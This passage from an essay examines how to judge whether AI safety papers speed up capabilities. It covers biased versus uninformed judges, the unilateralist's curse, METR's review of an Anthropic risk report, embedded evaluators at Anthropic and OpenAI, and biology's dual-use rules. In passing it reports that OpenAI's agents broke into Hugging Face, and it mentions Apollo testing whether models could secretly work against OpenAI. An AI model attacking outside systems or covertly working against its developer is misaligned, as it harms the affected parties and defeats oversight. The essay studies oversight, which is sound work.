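where X is how much safety progress it takes to make up for one unit of acceleration. By this formula, a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration beats a project with 1 and 0 whenever X is less than 9. The researcher thought X was small enough for this, and estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. The defender accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but didn't trust researchers to calculate it under competitive pressure, and preferred a simple rule that they should aim for minimal side effects.

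### What better information would settle

The table sorts the main disagreements by the evidence that would help, and by what would be left to argue about afterwards.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether imitation learning could have replaced RLHF in ChatGPT | The same model trained both ways on comparable data | Very little |
| Whether others would soon have developed RLHF | Developers' plans and messages from the time | A guess about decisions that nobody had to make |
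| Whether induction-heads research advanced frontier models | The architectures of those models and the history of their design | How long the same ideas would have taken without it |
| Whether honesty research has a side effect | Accuracy and sales before and after honesty training | Whether to count commercial usefulness |
| How much acceleration is acceptable | Better estimates of both effects | The value of X, and whom to trust with the calculation |

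Frontier developers hold most of the evidence in the middle column. An outside reviewer who is shown some of a developer's private knowledge could examine that evidence without making it public. This review would help least with claims about what would have happened otherwise. For example, even complete records from OpenAI could not show what Schulman would have done if someone had argued with him.

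Disagreements about definitions are easier to deal with. Christiano and his critic found within a few messages that they meant different things by "investment", and their estimates then moved much closer together. Judges could likewise avoid the honesty dispute by answering separately whether a method makes models more capable and whether it makes them easier to sell. For the invented paper, the first answer would cover the 5% saving and the second would cover the readable units, which might persuade a hospital or a bank to buy a model it would otherwise have considered too opaque.

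## Weighing bias against ignorance and combining judges

A safety paper's authors and the staff of frontier developers know the most about the paper, but they also have the most at stake in the verdict. Peer reviewers have less at stake but know less. Anyone who relies on just one of these groups, such as a funder deciding whether to request a delay, has to accept some bias or some ignorance.

Economists have studied the choice between biased experts and less-informed judges in other fields. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give lobbying, management consulting and financial advice as examples of settings where decisions depend on better-informed experts with their own interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*,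 asked when the decision-maker should let the expert decide instead. None of these papers is about AI or scientific publishing, so applying their models to safety papers is an extrapolation.

### A biased expert or a neutral novice

Let x be a paper's true side effect, from 0 (none) to 1 (very large), with every value equally likely. A judge gives a verdict v, and the cost of being wrong is

(v − x)².

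A neutral judge who knows nothing about the paper does best by always answering 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose the authors know x exactly but want the verdict to be lower by an amount b. If the funder lets them decide, they answer x − b, which gives a squared error of b². They are better judges than the neutral judge as long as b is below 1/√12, or about 0.29.

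With b = 0.1, letting the authors decide leads to a loss of only 0.01. In this model, the funder does worse by asking them for the number and then making the decision itself. If the funder believed whatever they said, authors whose paper deserves 0.6 would report 0.5. A funder who knew this would add 0.1 to every report, but then the authors would report 0.4, and so on, so the funder can't believe any exact report.

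Sobel and Crawford showed that the expert can still credibly say which of several ranges contains the true value. When b = 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, which here run from 0 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1. A funder who hears "low" answers 0.35, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" answers 0.85. Authors whose paper deserves 0.8 would like a verdict of 0.7. Since 0.85 is closer to that than 0.35 is, they tell the truth. But "low" now covers everything from a harmless paper to a fairly worrying one, and the average cost is

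(0.7³ + 0.3³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

That is about three times the loss from letting the authors decide. The funder removes the bias on average but misses most of the detail. Dessein found more generally that handing over the decision beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

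A neutral judge who learns even a little can become more accurate than the authors. Suppose a peer reviewer asks for the two-step test, and the result narrows x to a range 0.3 wide. Answering with the middle of that range gives an expected squared error of 0.3²/12, or 0.0075, which is less than the authors' 0.01. A measurement that a stranger can check may therefore be more useful than an expert opinion with only a modest bias.

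### Unknown bias and unknown truth

In the model, the funder knows how biased the authors are. In practice nobody does, and even the direction of the bias can depend on the audience. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so the possibility of a large bias matters a great deal. If b is usually 0.1 but sometimes 0.5, letting the authors decide becomes worse than the ignorant verdict once the chance of the larger bias exceeds about 31%.

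Blume and colleagues mention a variant by other economists in which the decision-maker is unsure of the expert's bias. An impartial expert can then still report some values exactly, but only towards the end of the scale that a biased expert would avoid. If authors tend to understate side effects, reports of large side effects are the believable ones. This fits the earlier conclusion that authors' concessions should change a reader's estimate more than their denials.

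The model also assumes that the expert knows a safety paper's true side effect, but nobody does. If the authors' honest estimate has a typical error of 0.25, because they can't see what developers already use, letting them decide gives an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.25², or about 0.073, which is barely better than the novice's 0.083. And since the true effect seldom becomes known later, a funder can't learn from past verdicts how biased or accurate a judge is.

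### Two judges and their errors

The squared cost treats misses and false alarms alike and doesn't account for using more than one judge, so counting errors is better here. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety papers have a notable side effect, and a judge catches 60% of those 50 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. The judge flags 30 papers correctly and 95 incorrectly, so only 24% of the 125 flags are right. These numbers are invented, but as with the Fable 5 safeguard, most flags are false alarms because the target is rare.

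A second judge with the same error rates can help in two ways, as long as the two make their errors independently.

| Rule for flagging a paper | Side effects caught, of 50 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Either of two judges is enough | 42 | About 180 | 19% |
| Both judges must agree | 18 | About 10 | 65% |

Moving from one judge to the "either" rule catches 12 more side effects but adds about 86 false alarms. Moving from the "both" rule to one judge has the same effect. So the "either" rule is best if a miss is worse than about seven false alarms, and the "both" rule is best if a miss is less bad than that. A single judge is never the best choice, except to save time.

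How bad a false alarm is depends on what follows it. If a flag leads to an email asking the invented group for a training run with equal computing power, 180 false alarms may be tolerable. If a flag stops publication, the same false alarms would hold up almost a fifth of all harmless safety research. One could therefore send the roughly 222 papers flagged by the "either" rule to a better-informed reviewer. If that reviewer recognised 80% of the real side effects and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, about 34 correct flags and 9 incorrect ones would remain.

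Combining two judges helps less if they have the same blind spots. Suppose 15 of the 50 side effects depend on private knowledge that neither judge has. The 30 that each judge catches must then come from the other 35, and even if their errors on those 35 are independent, together they catch about 34 instead of 42. If 50 of each judge's 95 false alarms are also the same, requiring both to agree leaves at least 50 false alarms instead of about 10. A second academic reviewer is likely to add less than the table suggests, because both reviewers lack the same information. Pairing an academic with someone from a frontier developer would probably add more, even if the second person were no more accurate.

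### Five holders of the same result

Judges can also end up combined by accident, when several groups find the same thing. Suppose five groups have independently discovered a method with a notable side effect, each group has a 40% chance of missing it, and a group that misses it will publish. The chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

With only one group, it would be 0.4. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that when several people can each take a step alone, and each acts on her own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best for everyone, even if they all care only about the common good.

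Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder has often paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the group that publishes first is likely the one that most underestimated the danger.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. For example, the groups might discuss the matter and vote. The table shows how three rules would work for the five groups if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless method.

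| Rule for publishing | Method with a side effect gets out | Harmless method stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may publish | 92% | Almost never |
| A majority must approve | 32% | 1% |
| All five must approve | 1% | 41% |

A majority vote removes most of the unilateralist's curse with few drawbacks. Requiring unanimity replaces the curse with the opposite problem, in which the most nervous group decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, makes this objection and adds that a majority may be less independent than it looks. It argues that if most people take their view from the same guru, a naive count makes that guru's opinion look like a broad consensus and a varied minority look like lone dissenters. It also notes that Bostrom and colleagues had doubts about whether their principle of conformity would have done good in the past.

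For safety papers, the more practical obstacle is that the five groups rarely know of one another. The university group cannot consult a developer that found the same 5% saving two years ago and kept quiet, but it can allow for groups it doesn't know about. If it believes several others could have found the saving and nobody has published it, they may have thought it unwise to publish, or too dull.

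### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

An outside reviewer who sees some of a developer's private knowledge could reduce both bias and ignorance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried this role several times. Its early work with developers was mostly informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes trial evaluations before a model's release, for which companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing.

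The closest case to judging side effects is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

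Anthropic showed a small team at METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. With this material, METR found weaknesses that readers couldn't see in the public report. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who ticked it might have meant 1% or 49%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, which might have influenced their answers.

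Five of the 16 participants had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's (2026) summary of the original review, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR learned this from Anthropic in correspondence and expected the company to correct the report. Authors are prone to motivated reasoning of this kind, where they check only the answers they don't like, and here an outsider with access spotted it.

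METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Private access was therefore more useful for showing how weak the company's argument was than for determining how high the risk was.

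Anthropic had a lot of control over this review. It supplied the documents, and METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A mutual confidentiality agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive passages and, because the process was still a trial, block publication, but Anthropic did neither. It had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove passages but not block a whole review.

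METR's approach would also work for research papers, although METR used it to judge a model and an argument about it. A developer could state that it already uses the invented group's method, and METR could search the developer's code and logs and publish whether the evidence supports the statement. But METR could not get through 222 flagged papers at the pace of its past reviews. It took about nine weeks to review one section of one report, from receiving the first documents on 6 March to publishing on 8 May. It repeated the exercise for Anthropic's August 2026 report and published its review on 5 November.

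### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have since started letting evaluators in, on different terms.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic chose METR, which is so far the only organisation at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, but METR doesn't. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks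 a removal was justified.

One of those categories, model architecture, matters a great deal for judging side effects. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees may not share details of it with the METR team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, instead lists architecture among the details Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. If Infobae is right, METR can't find out whether Anthropic already has a design like the invented group's. If UA.News is right, METR could find out but might not be able to explain publicly how it knows.

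Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has less of this problem. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though it still depends on developers for access.

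OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines descriptions of the assessors' tasks and access from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months inside the company, with staff whom OpenAI selects |
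| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not defined further |

OpenAI picked the assessors and in many cases also approves the individual members of their teams. Critics say the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist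 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A judge of side effects would need to talk to employees who aren't on an interview list, since the engineer who remembers that a similar method failed three years ago may not be on it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms for using what employees tell it. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

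Those terms would suit a claim that a developer "already had" a method. A formal confirmation is worth more than a remark in a meeting, and an announced refusal is also informative. But employees have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

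None of the four OpenAI assessors has the job of judging whether research papers advance capabilities. Goodfire's work might itself advance capabilities, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and tools for debugging a training run may well make training more efficient. Goodfire also intends to publish its findings, so somebody should probably apply the two-step test to them.

Access doesn't guarantee expertise or enough time either. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff members and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Evaluators also say their science is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood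 Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. It is similarly difficult to ensure that a forecast from a small training run means much outside the settings of that run.

Every outside reviewer is also another place where a secret can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A reviewer who knew which methods five competing developers use would be a much more attractive target.

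### Closed networks of trusted researchers

Researchers could also share risky results among themselves without involving any company. A 2023 forum post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, proposed a network of people from different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. The author guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but thought it would reach them before it had made AI safe. Interpretability researchers would then have to start working in private.

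The post leaves open who would choose the members and what they could publish outside the network. One commenter wanted confidentiality agreements, central lists of trusted people and perhaps a forum separate from the public internet, and accepted that these measures would slow research.

A network would give the invented group a second opinion before the preprint is public, which peer review can't do. If a member notices that one of the charts suggests a better order for training data, the group can still remove it. But the network would be less help with private knowledge. Members who work for frontier developers would still owe their employers confidentiality, so they couldn't tell the group that its method is already known.

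The network could also be subject to the unilateralist's curse. If it has 50 members, and each has a 1% chance per year of deciding that some result is harmless and passing it on, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Keeping the network small reduces both that risk and the variety of opinions. People who join because they worry about capabilities may also share blind spots.

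Another commenter on the post thought that it underestimated the harm of secrecy. Interpretability research produces tools as well as insights, and tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would prefer a world where capabilities were six months further along but everyone could easily look inside their models. A different objection was that if cautious researchers stop sharing their work, the fastest progress will come from people who share everything and expect no problems with alignment. Both objections are stronger for a detection tool than for the 5% saving, which the group could leave out of its preprint without making the readable units less useful.

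### Dual-use review in biology

Biologists have had a system for similar judgements for more than a decade. Under a US policy that took effect in 2015, scientists at institutions with federal funding for life sciences had to report work with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and say whether it might have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A committee at the institution then decided whether the work was "dual-use research of concern", meaning that others could directly misapply it to do great harm. If it was, the institution wrote a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how to communicate the results, and the funding agency had to approve it.

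The institution chose the committee's members, so it was in effect reviewing its own staff, much like an AI company reviewing its own papers. The policy did not require the committee to publish its verdicts on individual projects. But the funder gave a second opinion before results were public, and it could attach conditions to its money, as AI safety funders can.

The government developed these rules after an episode that showed how unstable expert verdicts can be. By 2011, two US-funded teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. No one had stopped the work when it was funded, and the government's biosecurity advisory board considered the papers only shortly before publication. In December 2011, the board recommended leaving out key details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more from the scientists, it voted unanimously to publish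 one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both appeared that year. The board may have been right to change its mind, but the same experts had reached opposite verdicts on much the same work within four months.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) cites the team that synthesised the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and published the result. Other researchers might have held back, but one team was enough to make the work public. The team was at a Canadian university and had company funding, so the US rules did not apply to it. Rules for safety research that covered only one country's grants, or only one network's members, would have the same gap.

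US policy has been unsettled since May 2025. The government had written a broader policy in 2024, with a longer list of pathogens and a stricter federal review for those that might cause a pandemic. A day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and told agencies in the meantime to suspend funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research.

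The most useful idea for AI may be the first step of the 2015 policy, which asks whether a project uses one of 15 listed agents. A scientist can answer that without forecasting anything, and bias has little room to affect the answer. A funder or conference could similarly ask authors whether their method changes how a general-purpose model is trained, or whether it lowered computing costs in any of their experiments. The invented group would have to answer yes to both, whatever it thought of its 5%. A list of questions would still miss papers like the one on induction heads, which changed nothing about training and mattered only because of what other people built from it.
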